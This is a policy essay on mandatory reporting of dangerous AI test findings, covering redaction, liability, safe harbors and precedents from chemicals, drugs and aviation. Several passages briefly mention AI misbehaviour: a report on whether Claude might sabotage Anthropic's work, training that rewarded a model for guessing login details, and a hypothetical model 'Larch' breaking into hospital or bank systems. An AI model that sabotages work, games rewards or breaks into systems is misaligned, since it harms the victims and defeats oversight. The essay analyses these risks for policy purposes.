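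Industry positions on SB 53 give the objection only limited support. Anthropic backed the bill, which fits the objection. But TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represent many of the largest technology companies, opposed it unless amended, and the Chamber of Progress, another industry group, opposed it outright. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments. Still, if the bill had clearly favored large companies, more of them would presumably have supported it.

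The usual reply to the objection is that revenue and computing thresholds spare small firms. CIRCIA lacks a high threshold, and CRN's 2024 news article *CISA* reports that CISA classed 310,855 of the 316,244 organisations covered by its proposed rule as small. The AI laws target large companies instead. California's legislators raised the revenue threshold for SB 53's heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, and developers below it can publish a simpler transparency report. The Commerce Department concluded that its rule would have no significant effect on small companies, because they could rarely afford enough computing power to be covered.

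At present costs, this is a good answer for a duty that consists mainly of sending reports. It may become weaker as chips improve, because training a model with 10²⁶ operations will get cheaper and a fixed threshold will gradually cover smaller companies. The Commerce Department expected the number of covered companies to grow and planned to update its threshold.

### Small companies with dangerous models

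Thresholds also exempt small companies with dangerous models. Suppose a start-up with 30 employees and $20 million in revenue trains a model on biological data, using 10²⁴ operations. Its testers find that the model could be as much help as Larch to someone making a weapon. SB 53 would not require the start-up to report the finding, or even an incident that killed someone, because the model is far below the law's computing threshold. The start-up may also have weaker security than a large developer, which would make the finding more urgent.

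ITIF, a technology policy think tank, made a similar criticism of the Commerce Department's threshold in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024). It argued that some models trained with a lot of computing power pose little threat, while better models trained with less could be far riskier. It proposed performance thresholds that officials would update over time. It also worried about open-source projects, which do not fit ordinary ideas of ownership and possession. If volunteers in several countries build a model together, it may be unclear who has to report.

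A performance threshold would cover the biology start-up, but it would be expensive to apply. A company can look up its revenue and estimate its computing power in an afternoon, whereas it has to test a model to learn what the model can do. Many small companies would therefore pay for tests only to discover that the law did not apply to them. CISA expected the same kind of waste from CIRCIA, but there each organisation would spend only 17 minutes reading, which costs much less than a panel of expert biologists.

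It would be cheaper to keep computing thresholds but set a lower one for models trained mainly on biological data, as President Biden's 2023 order did. Companies above the lower threshold but with little revenue would have to report any severe danger they found, but would be exempt from duties with high fixed costs, such as round-the-clock monitoring. The start-up would then pay about $6,000 for its one report, or 0.03% of its revenue, and almost nothing in a year without findings. This would still miss a general-purpose model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations that was unusually good at hacking. Lowering the general threshold would cover that model, but also many companies whose models pose little danger.

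## Would reports give away trade secrets or dangerous information?

Suppose the developer of the fictional model Larch reports its biology result to a government office on March 6, 87 days before the planned release. Anyone who got hold of the report would learn that the company has an unreleased model, roughly how good it is, and that it could help someone make a weapon. A rival could use this to plan its own launch. The report would be much less useful to a terrorist, unless it also contained the model's answers.

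### What a report could reveal

| Information | Who could misuse it | What an official usually needs |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model's abilities | Rivals, and people trading shares in a listed developer | The ability, and who has access to the model |
| Training methods | Rivals and foreign AI programmes | Little, until someone investigates the cause |
| The pace of progress | Rivals and foreign governments | The trend, for planning |
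| Unpatched weaknesses in software or safeguards | Criminals and spies, including the government's own | Whether the people who can fix the weakness know about it |
| Instructions for an attack or a weapon | Criminals and terrorists | The experts' verdict and how they reached it |

A first notice hardly needs to mention training methods, but a full explanation of what went wrong might have to. When Anthropic found that some of its training exercises rewarded a model for guessing login details, it couldn't explain this without describing part of how it trains models to use computers. It published that explanation voluntarily, so at least some details of this kind aren't worth keeping secret.

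The pace of progress is harder to hide, because reports that are harmless individually can reveal it together. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out how informative the date is when a model became available to most of a company's staff. That date puts an unreleased model on the same timeline as the public ones. Someone who saw a year of dated reports from one developer could reconstruct much of the timeline without reading any technical details.

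The government itself might misuse a report, and the clearest case is a report of an unpatched software flaw. Since 2021, China has required companies to report newly found software flaws to a ministry within 48 hours. A year later, Microsoft suggested that this rule had probably helped Chinese state hackers, who were using more flaws that had no fix yet. The American agencies that now invite voluntary reports of AI control incidents include the NSA, which both defends American computer systems and breaks into foreign ones. If Larch found a flaw in hospital software, it would be safer for the developer to tell the software's maker at once and, until a fix was ready, to tell the regulator only that it had done so.

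Officials rarely need dangerous instructions either. A report that four of five specialists judged that a dangerous plan would work is enough for officials to decide whether to act, and the company can keep the plan itself. If officials doubted the specialists' judgment, other specialists with security clearance could read the plan on the company's premises.

### What the law protects

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but exempts trade secrets and confidential business information. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a business no longer has to show that publication would do it substantial competitive harm to use this exemption. Information qualifies if the business normally keeps it private, at least when the government promised to do the same. A federal official who leaks a trade secret can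 lose their job and go to prison for up to a year.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered safety data that a pesticide maker had to give the government. The Court treated trade secrets as property, so the government could owe compensation if it published data it had promised to keep confidential. A clear promise of secrecy in an AI reporting law would therefore give companies a fairly strong claim if officials broke that promise.

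Besides its public-records exemption, California's SB 53 requires Cal OES to restrict internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before passing a report to another government body, but the law doesn't ban sharing. The EU's AI Act requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data and to delete it when it is no longer needed. Prompt deletion leaves less for a thief to steal, but it also removes old reports that could help officials spot a pattern.

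These rules restrain officials and people who request records, but they do little to stop hackers. Every additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. Under Moran's bill, for example, the Secretary of Commerce would inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about each report.

Companies can also claim too much secrecy. Under SB 53, a developer may redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. A reporting rule could go further by requiring companies to send the regulator both the full report and a proposed public version.

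Something similar has worked on a small scale. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work (METR, 2026). METR received the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and assessed the redactions against set criteria, including their scope and justification. Readers couldn't see the passages, but they knew an outside reviewer had. A regulator could also be given the power to reverse unjustified redactions, which METR lacked.

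### One store of every developer's worst findings

A government office that received all these reports would be an obvious target for hackers. In January 2024, hackers got into a CISA system that held chemical plants' assessments of their own weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken data, but it had to warn the plants of a possible theft. CISA is also among the agencies that invite reports of AI control incidents.

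Outside evaluators already have to protect sensitive information from attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes no sensitive information got out in either case. It still treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

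A central store of findings could add to the risk of exposure. Suppose that ten developers each hold a tenth of the industry's findings, and that each has an independent 2% chance in a given year of a break-in that exposes everything it holds. The expected share of findings exposed that year is 2%, and the chance that all of them are exposed is practically zero. Now suppose that a government office holds copies of everything and has the same 2% chance of a break-in. The expected share exposed rises to just under 4%, and there is a 2% chance that everything is exposed at once.

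Those figures overstate the harm if the reports are short, because a company's own systems also hold the model's weights, transcripts and code, which short reports would omit. The store could hold only the brief notices, and officials could inspect the evidence at the developers' sites. Officials would then depend on the company to preserve the evidence, so this would work only alongside a record-keeping rule.

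The office could also limit what each staff member sees. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed". At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. An office of two to eight people could easily use codenames too, but restricting each person's access to reports would be harder, because someone has to read every company's reports to notice that three of them describe the same fault.

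### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, provides the best current evidence of what a company will disclose and what it will withhold. METR examined how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the development of their successors. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

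Brinsa writes that METR's access lasted from August 12 to October 29. The access covered interviews with researchers, data on training, and the benchmark results of models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Anthropic then let METR publish its main conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to tell readers where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, and did so.

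The evidence that remained public leaves a lot of room for doubt. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a speed-up of about 1.9 times, but other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave between 1.1 and 2.9. A reader who saw only these figures could believe very little had changed. METR's greater confidence rests partly on evidence that only it and Anthropic have seen, and it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

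Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that scores from released models alone would support the view that progress jumped once and was otherwise unchanged, but that scores from internal models rule this out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic also redacted its analysis of what might slow progress down. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment at all.

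Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to an Associated Press report that Brinsa cites, he defended them as protecting commercial secrets that competitors could use to speed up their own work. This argument is reasonable and partly about safety, since a faster race would leave everyone less time for precautions. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, so an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic made a doubtful redaction for safety or for commercial advantage.

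Secrecy also hinders safety research. In September, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI are still too immature for an outside body simply to audit a company and certify the result. In this view, researchers can't develop good standards if they have to rely on judgements they can't examine. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The argument counts against confidential reports as well as redacted ones, because an official with no settled method can misjudge a finding as easily as a company can, and nobody else would be able to notice.

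Trade secrecy is a poor excuse for what Anthropic left out of the public version of its August risk report. In that version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". That sentence reveals no training method. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review came out 113 days after that date. If Anthropic had been required to report to government, officials could have read the less certain version in August.

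### The terms for outside assessors

In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Instead, it would give evaluators deep access and let them publish their reasoning. A month later, OpenAI announced its own arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors.

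The table compares these terms with those of two METR projects at Anthropic that came out at about the same time.

| | METR's October review of the risk report's misalignment section | METR's November assessment | Anthropic's terms of October 15 | OpenAI's terms of November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The internal risk report only | Non-public data and staff interviews; Anthropic could decline requests | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
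| Redaction | Any part | Any non-public information | Predefined categories; Anthropic decides what falls into them | Confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic could veto it | METR controlled its conclusions | No veto | Independent, but OpenAI can request a delay |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) sets out the October 15 terms. They are better for the evaluator than the earlier ones, though a category such as "commercially sensitive" can be very broad if the company decides what it covers. OpenAI's right to request a delay matters more for real-time reporting. A delay of a few weeks does little harm to a study of long-term trends but could make a warning about a hacking model useless.

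The formal terms don't reliably predict what a company will remove. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it was done under the strictest terms in the table. In November, under terms that gave it less control, Anthropic redacted heavily. The subject probably explains the difference, because a judgement about whether models misbehave is far less useful to a rival than data on how to train them faster. Most reports of test findings would resemble the October review in this respect.

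These arrangements also weaken the argument that companies can't safely show their secrets to anyone. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave the nonprofit METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company received a private report and approved which non-public facts METR could publish. The report on Larch would contain much less than these companies shared with METR.

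But the companies chose METR, agreed to its terms and could have withdrawn. The Frontier Risk Report offered participants a "silent exit", so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and left. Companies would have none of these options under a compulsory rule, and a government can also punish them or delay a release. Their willingness to confide in METR is therefore only modest evidence that they would be as candid with a regulator.

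Developers should be able to redact or delay only what is published. If a developer could also redact the version it sends to officials, the government would learn no more than the public does. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would get around the redactions in one case. A subpoena works only when Congress already knows that something is missing, and here it knew because METR had the right to mention the redactions.

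Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The proposal would be much more useful for reporting if it let evaluators tell officials about findings they can't publish.

### Sharing between companies

Much of what a developer learns from a bad test would help other developers more than an official. The members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to exchange such information, but they are also one another's main competitors. A developer can warn the others about a faulty sandbox setting with little harm to itself, but if it reports a major new ability, its rivals learn what is possible and roughly when to expect it. If Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers, it is unlikely to send them the same evidence through the Forum.

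Antitrust law gives companies another reason for caution, or at least an excuse. US law forbids competitors from agreeing to fix prices or limit output. If Larch's developer told a rival about the biology result and both then held back their models for two months, the delay might benefit the public but could look like an agreement to limit output. Good intentions may not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

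Sharing technical warnings carries much less antitrust risk. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that companies could generally exchange technical details of cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, and Congress added an explicit exemption in 2015. A similar exemption for AI test findings could cover the fault, the test and the fix, but exclude prices, customers and release dates. The 2015 law was temporary and lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025, so Congress should make the AI exemption permanent.

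Anonymous alerts from a government office would reduce the antitrust risk further. Each company would decide separately how to respond, which would look much less like an agreement between rivals.

Keeping the source secret is hard in such a small industry. If the office warned that "a developer" had found a model able to plan a biological attack, and only three companies had models that advanced, the two that hadn't reported it would each have only two suspects. The office could combine several reports into one alert, but that would delay the warning. For a technical fault, it could instead send every developer a routine instruction, such as "check by Friday whether your test machines can reach the public internet", without revealing that anyone had reported a problem. That check would have been enough to expose the misconfiguration behind Anthropic's break-ins.

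### Can the government compel a company to speak?

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to make people speak, and companies have used it to challenge disclosure laws. Courts are most tolerant of laws that require factual disclosures. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can generally require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome.

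Recent cases in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, show the limits of this tolerance. A California law required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation, for the state to publish. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court found the requirement probably unconstitutional because it made companies take positions on controversial subjects.

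The AI company xAI raised a similar objection in a December 2025 lawsuit against a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argued that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. The ruling is encouraging for disclosure laws, but a trial court made it at an early stage of the case.

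A duty to report confidentially should be easier to defend than a duty to publish, because a company that reports confidentially does not have to criticise its own product in front of customers, and nobody will mistake the government's message for the company's view. Companies already send regulators confidential information such as tax returns and data on experimental drugs.

Keeping reports confidential doesn't fully remove the objection, though. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a children's privacy law that required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and to give the state those assessments on request. California pointed out that the assessments would stay confidential, but the court said the First Amendment could still apply and found the requirement probably unconstitutional. It relied partly on *Americans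 for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made charities give California the names of their major donors in confidence. The state had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of those filings on its website, so poor security can weaken a government's legal case.

The content of the report therefore matters as much as its audience. "Larch broke into the replica control system in three of ten attempts" is a fact about a product, but "Larch materially increases catastrophic risk" is closer to an opinion, and a company could object to having to express it. An AI model's success at hacking is also much further from political debate than a definition of hate speech. A law would probably have the best chance in court if it required companies to report the test, the result, the dates and the safeguards, and left officials to judge how serious the danger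 was.

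## Would a duty to report make companies test less or say less?

A report kept confidential from rivals still records what a company knew and when. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. A company worried about this can run fewer tests or write down less about the results.

Economists have worried that mandatory disclosure could lead companies to test their products less. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell used a theoretical model to show that companies may learn more about their products' dangers when disclosure is voluntary, because they can stay silent about bad news. A mandatory rule makes companies disclose more of what they already know, but it can give them less reason to investigate.

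### When a test is worth running

If a company always reports what it finds, it will run a test when

*V* > *C* + *p* × *L*

where *V* is the test's value to the company, *C* is its cost, *p* is the chance of a reportable finding and *L* is the loss the company expects from reporting one.

Suppose a hacking test of Larch is worth $2 million to its developer and costs $0.5 million to run. The test has a 20% chance of producing a reportable finding, and reporting it would cost the developer $10 million in delays, lawsuits and lost customers. The expected cost of testing is 0.5 + 0.2 × 10 = $2.5 million, which is more than the test is worth, so the developer doesn't run it. If reporting would cost $5 million instead, the expected cost falls to $1.5 million and the developer runs the test. The developer breaks even when reporting would cost $7.5 million.

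The developer could also run the test and hide the result. Suppose it would lose $30 million if a hidden finding came out. Heavier penalties for concealment would raise that figure, and whistleblower protection would raise the chance of exposure. The table gives the developer's expected gain or loss, in millions of dollars, when the chance of exposure is 10% ("weak detection") or 50% ("strong detection"). In the last row, the law also requires the test, and skipping it costs an average of $1 million in fines.

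| | No test | Test and report | Test and hide | Best choice for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak detection | 0 | −0.5 | 0.9 | Test and hide |
| Weak detection, loss from reporting halved | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Test and hide |
| Strong detection | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | No test |
| Strong detection, loss from reporting halved | 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | Test and report |
| Strong detection and a duty to test | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | Test and report |

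With these numbers, better detection alone leads a company that hides bad results to stop looking for them. Leniency alone doesn't work either, because the company still loses less by hiding bad results than by reporting them. It tests and reports only when strong detection is combined with leniency or a duty to test.

Under a duty to test, a developer may choose a quick test that is unlikely to find anything reportable, a problem that leniency avoids. Suppose a quick version of the hacking test costs $0.2 million, is worth $0.5 million to the developer and has a 5% chance of finding something reportable. If the quick test satisfies the law, the developer will choose it, because it has an expected loss of $0.2 million, compared with $0.5 million for the thorough test. If leniency halves the loss from reporting, the thorough test becomes the better choice, with an expected gain of $0.5 million,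 compared with $0.05 million for the quick one.

Most tests are probably worth much more to frontier developers than in this example. Developers need the results to decide which safeguards a model requires and to keep the promises in their safety policies, which California can enforce with fines. Ignorance is also an unreliable defence in a negligence case, because a court can ask what a reasonably careful company would have known. But in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the law professor Wendy Wagner argued that liability law rewards chemical manufacturers for not doing research, since victims who can't prove that a product caused their illness usually lose. A break-in by an AI agent leaves records that a victim can use as evidence. Wagner's argument applies better to weapons, because it would be much harder to prove that a model had helped someone make one.

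The record from 2026 is fairly encouraging. Anthropic kept searching its records after its first embarrassing disclosure, and OpenAI added a new test after the Hugging Face breach, though neither had been promised immunity. But nobody outside a company can count the tests it decides not to run. Companies are most likely to skip optional tests, such as a search through old records or a thorough trial of a model they don't plan to sell.

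The outside auditors promised under the White House accord could make both hiding and skipping tests riskier.

### How companies say less

Cybersecurity offers direct evidence that fear of lawsuits affects what companies write down. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to give plaintiffs a report that the security firm Mandiant had written about the bank's 2019 data breach. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people involved in such investigations for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often direct the investigations to keep the results privileged, meaning plaintiffs can't obtain them. Some lawyers tell investigators to leave out recommendations or not to write a report at all, which makes it harder for the company's own engineers to learn from the breach.

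An AI developer could do the same with a bad test result. Its safety team might discuss the result by phone, or describe it in a memo to a lawyer. A reporting form that requires specific facts about the test would leave less room for this than one that requires "a description of the risk". Stopping plaintiffs from using the report would help more, since such use is what the lawyers are worried about.

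### The change of approach in November

On October 9, the Super Intelligence Force warned developers that it would not tolerate late notification. On November 12, it urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report, for the next 12 months and possibly longer. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, cites an unnamed official who said that existing standards for regulatory action may be outdated and may discourage companies from sharing information.

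This was a considerable shift. In October, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the administration as wanting to use existing liability law to make AI companies behave responsibly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks argued that this would work better than new rules.

Accounts of the November meeting differ on which companies would benefit. Eastland describes the advice as an incentive for AI developers. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a discussion about protecting operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, when they report attacks. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a CSIS newsletter, says companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks would get at least 12 months of flexibility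 if they reported voluntarily and in good faith.

If Larch broke into a bank, the narrower version would protect the bank but might not protect Larch's developer. The meeting also covered national standards for how developers report safety incidents, so the task force may have intended both kinds of protection. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) correctly notes that Reuters described a discussion of options, not an adopted rule or a new legal protection. A developer's lawyers would therefore have little basis for telling the company to rely on advice the task force gave in a closed meeting.

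The advice also might not cover reports required by law, because its promise of leniency is for companies that report "voluntarily." And because it concerns cybersecurity, a developer that reported Larch's biology result could not be sure of leniency.

### What agencies can and cannot waive

A federal agency can usually choose not to bring a case, and the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts generally can't review that choice. An agency can also publish a policy of lower fines for companies that report promptly, or sign a settlement with one company.

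An agency can easily withdraw this kind of leniency. The usual time limit for seeking a federal civil penalty is five years, so an agency that holds off for 12 months may still have about four years to penalise the same conduct, unless it has signed a binding agreement not to.

Agencies also have no power over other people's claims. If Larch tampers with a hospital's server and injures a patient, the patient can sue under state law whatever federal regulators decide. The state's attorney general can enforce state law, shareholders of a listed developer can sue if the company misled them, and the European Commission can fine the developer. Only Congress could override the state claims, and it could not block a European fine.

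It is unclear how much a developer would owe in such a case. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) describes a debate over whether to hold developers responsible under the main federal computer-crime law, Federal Trade Commission rules or new legislation, and warns that existing law may give no clear answer. The computer-crime law mostly punishes people who intentionally access a system without permission, so it is difficult to apply to an agent that does this without being told to. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, who considers it unsettled whether a developer or a user is responsible for harm a model contributes to. This uncertainty probably makes companies more reluctant to report, because cautious lawyers will plan for a bad outcome.

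Suppose the $10 million that Larch's developer expects to lose by reporting consists of $2 million in federal penalties, $5 million from lawsuits and state law, and $3 million in lost business. If federal agencies waive all their penalties, the loss falls to $8 million and the right-hand side of the inequality falls to $2.1 million, but the developer still doesn't run the test. If Congress also halves the $5 million, the right-hand side falls to $1.6 million and the developer runs the test.

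Congress has already written a protection of this kind. Under CIRCIA, the 2022 cyber reporting law, plaintiffs can't obtain a company's report or use it as evidence, and regulators can't base an enforcement action on information they have only because the company reported it. Moran's AI bill takes a similar approach. The protection covers the report but not the underlying facts, so the injured patient could still sue using the hospital's own logs. This seems fair to both sides, because the patient is no worse off than if the developer had stayed silent. GovAI's proposal to pilot safe harbors would let Congress test whether such protection changes behaviour.

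Temporary protection gives companies only a weak incentive to share information. For example, the 2015 exemption for sharing information about cyber threats was due to lapse again on December 11, 2026, according to EconoTimes.

A safe harbor shouldn't stop officials from acting on what they learn. Part of the loss Larch's developer fears is that the government will ask it to delay the release, but the public may need that delay if the model can help make a biological weapon. Congress can reasonably promise not to punish a company for finding the danger, but promising to ignore the danger would defeat the purpose of the report.

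### Chemicals: a duty to report, but rarely a duty to test

US chemical companies have worked under a similar rule since 1977. Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) requires any company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The agency's guidance originally allowed 15 working days for a written report, and since 2003 it has allowed 30 calendar days. A study on rats can be enough to trigger the duty, even if no person has fallen ill. The Act also provides for inspections, subpoenas, penalties, lawsuits by citizens and protection for employees (U.S. Code, 2023).

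Even so, many companies left studies unreported for years. In February 1991, the agency offered them a one-time amnesty. EPA (1991) acknowledged complaints that very high penalties discouraged companies from searching their old files and reporting what they found. The law then allowed fines of up to $25,000 a day, so one study reported a year late could in theory cost a company $9.1 million. Under the amnesty, a company paid $6,000 for most studies and $15,000 for studies of effects on people, up to $1 million in total. A company paying the lower rate would reach that limit at 167 studies and could submit the rest for free. EPA also urged companies to submit studies as they found them, and warned that it would look unfavourably on requests for more time from any company that had submitted nothing by November 29.

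The journalists Dan Fagin and Marianne Lavelle reported in *Toxic Deception* (1996) that manufacturers turned over more than 10,000 studies in response. Companies probably included many borderline ones, since adding them cost so little. Still, the number suggests that the duty had worked badly for 14 years and that lower penalties for disclosure brought in a great deal of information. The chemical industry seems to have behaved more like the company in the table that tests and hides, or tests and forgets, than like the one that stops testing.

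It is less clear whether section 8(e) also discouraged new studies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2005 that EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when its reviews began. Only about 15% of companies' notices for new chemicals included any health or safety test data. Companies may have avoided tests whose results they might have to report, but testing is expensive and the law seldom required it, so they might have done just as little without a duty to report.

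Two later cases show how much milder the penalties were for companies that came forward. In 2006, 3M paid about $1.5 million, or roughly $6,200 per violation, for 244 TSCA violations it had found in an audit and disclosed. In 2005, DuPont agreed to a settlement worth $16.5 million over PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. EPA alleged that the company had known since 1981 that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her baby and had not reported it. DuPont admitted no liability. The settlement was a record for the agency at the time, but it was a weak deterrent because it equalled only about five hours of DuPont's sales.

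EPA later made leniency permanent through its Audit Policy, which can remove the punitive part of a fine if a company discloses a violation within 21 days of discovery. EPA's *Enforcement Response Policy* for TSCA reporting takes the Audit Policy into account. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) that the violations companies disclosed under the policy were typically minor compared with those EPA found itself. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that facilities were more likely to disclose violations when regulators had recently inspected them or singled them out for closer attention. An AI safe harbor without inspections might therefore attract mostly reports of small problems.

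The Audit Policy excludes violations that a company finds through monitoring the law already requires. An AI law that combined a safe harbor with a duty to test would have to drop that exclusion, or the most important findings would get no protection.

The comparison with chemicals is weakest on old test results, which lose their value faster in AI. A chemical doesn't change, so a rat study from 1975 was still useful in 1991. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, and a finding about the first may be of little use in judging the third. An amnesty for old results would therefore be less useful in AI than it was for chemicals, and a safe harbor should mainly reward companies for reporting quickly. An amnesty could still lead companies to disclose unreported break-ins, whose victims need to know.

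### Drug trials: companies have to test

A drug company can't avoid bad results by not testing, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) won't approve a new drug without clinical trials. During the trials, the company has 15 calendar days to report a suspected side effect that is both serious and unexpected, and seven if it is fatal or life-threatening. The 15-day rule also covers findings from animal or laboratory tests that suggest a significant risk to people. Larch's biology result is very similar to such findings, because it shows a danger before anyone is hurt. Under FDA rules, a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm.

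The seven-day deadline runs from when the company first receives the information, but the 15-day deadline runs from when the company decides that the information qualifies, which gives it some control over when that report is due.

The main problem with these reports has been their number. Jonathan Jarow and colleagues at the FDA found that the agency's office for cancer drugs received an average of 17,686 urgent reports a year from 2006 to 2014. When they checked a random sample of 160 from 2015, only 22 were informative. A company can get into trouble for leaving out a report but loses little by sending a useless one. An AI rule that carries heavy penalties and is vague about what must be reported could easily have the same effect, and companies would appear open while telling officials almost nothing.

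Compliance with the deadlines is easier to measure for drugs already on sale, for which companies also have 15 days to report serious and unexpected side effects. Paul Ma and colleagues examined about 1.6 million such reports from 2004 to 2014 in *JAMA Internal Medicine* (2015). About 10% reached the FDA late, and reports of deaths were more likely to be late than other reports. Companies may have held back the worst news, though deaths can also take longer to investigate. Even so, 90% on time is a good record for a rule that covers so many events.

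Companies and universities have complied much less with a reporting duty that gave them more time but that regulators did not enforce. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public register, usually within a year of completion. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found in *The Lancet* (2020) that sponsors had posted results on time for only 41% of the 4,209 trials whose results were due, and on time or late for 64%. The FDA could have fined sponsors more than $10,000 a day for missing results but had not fined anyone by then.

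Drug regulation is a better model for AI than chemical regulation in that it combines a duty to test with a duty to report. But the FDA's power comes from controlling what companies can sell, and no US agency has that power over AI models. Before a trial, a drug company also writes down what it will measure and how. AI developers still disagree about what many of their tests show, so a company that wants to avoid reporting a result can argue afterwards that the test was faulty. Requiring developers to set a threshold before each important test would make that argument harder, even if every company chose a different one.

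### Aviation: protection for people who admit mistakes

Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send in confidential accounts of mistakes and close calls, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within 10 days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspend their licence, though it may still record the violation. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

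By the late 2010s, NASA was receiving about 100,000 reports a year. It says it has never revealed the identity of anyone who reported. NASA also warns that, because reporting is voluntary, the figures can't be used to measure how often a problem occurs. For the same reason, nobody can calculate what share of close calls people report.

Denmark tried something closer to the proposed AI rule. A 2001 law required aviation staff to report close calls, made it an offence not to, and protected staff who filed reports from punishment and exposure. Peter Nørbjerg, of the Danish air traffic service Naviair, says reports from controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. That rise is too large to be explained by more close calls, so controllers must have left most of them unreported before the law. Denmark introduced the duty and the protection together, so we can't tell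 how much each contributed. But the result is strong evidence that a compulsory system doesn't have to make people less candid.

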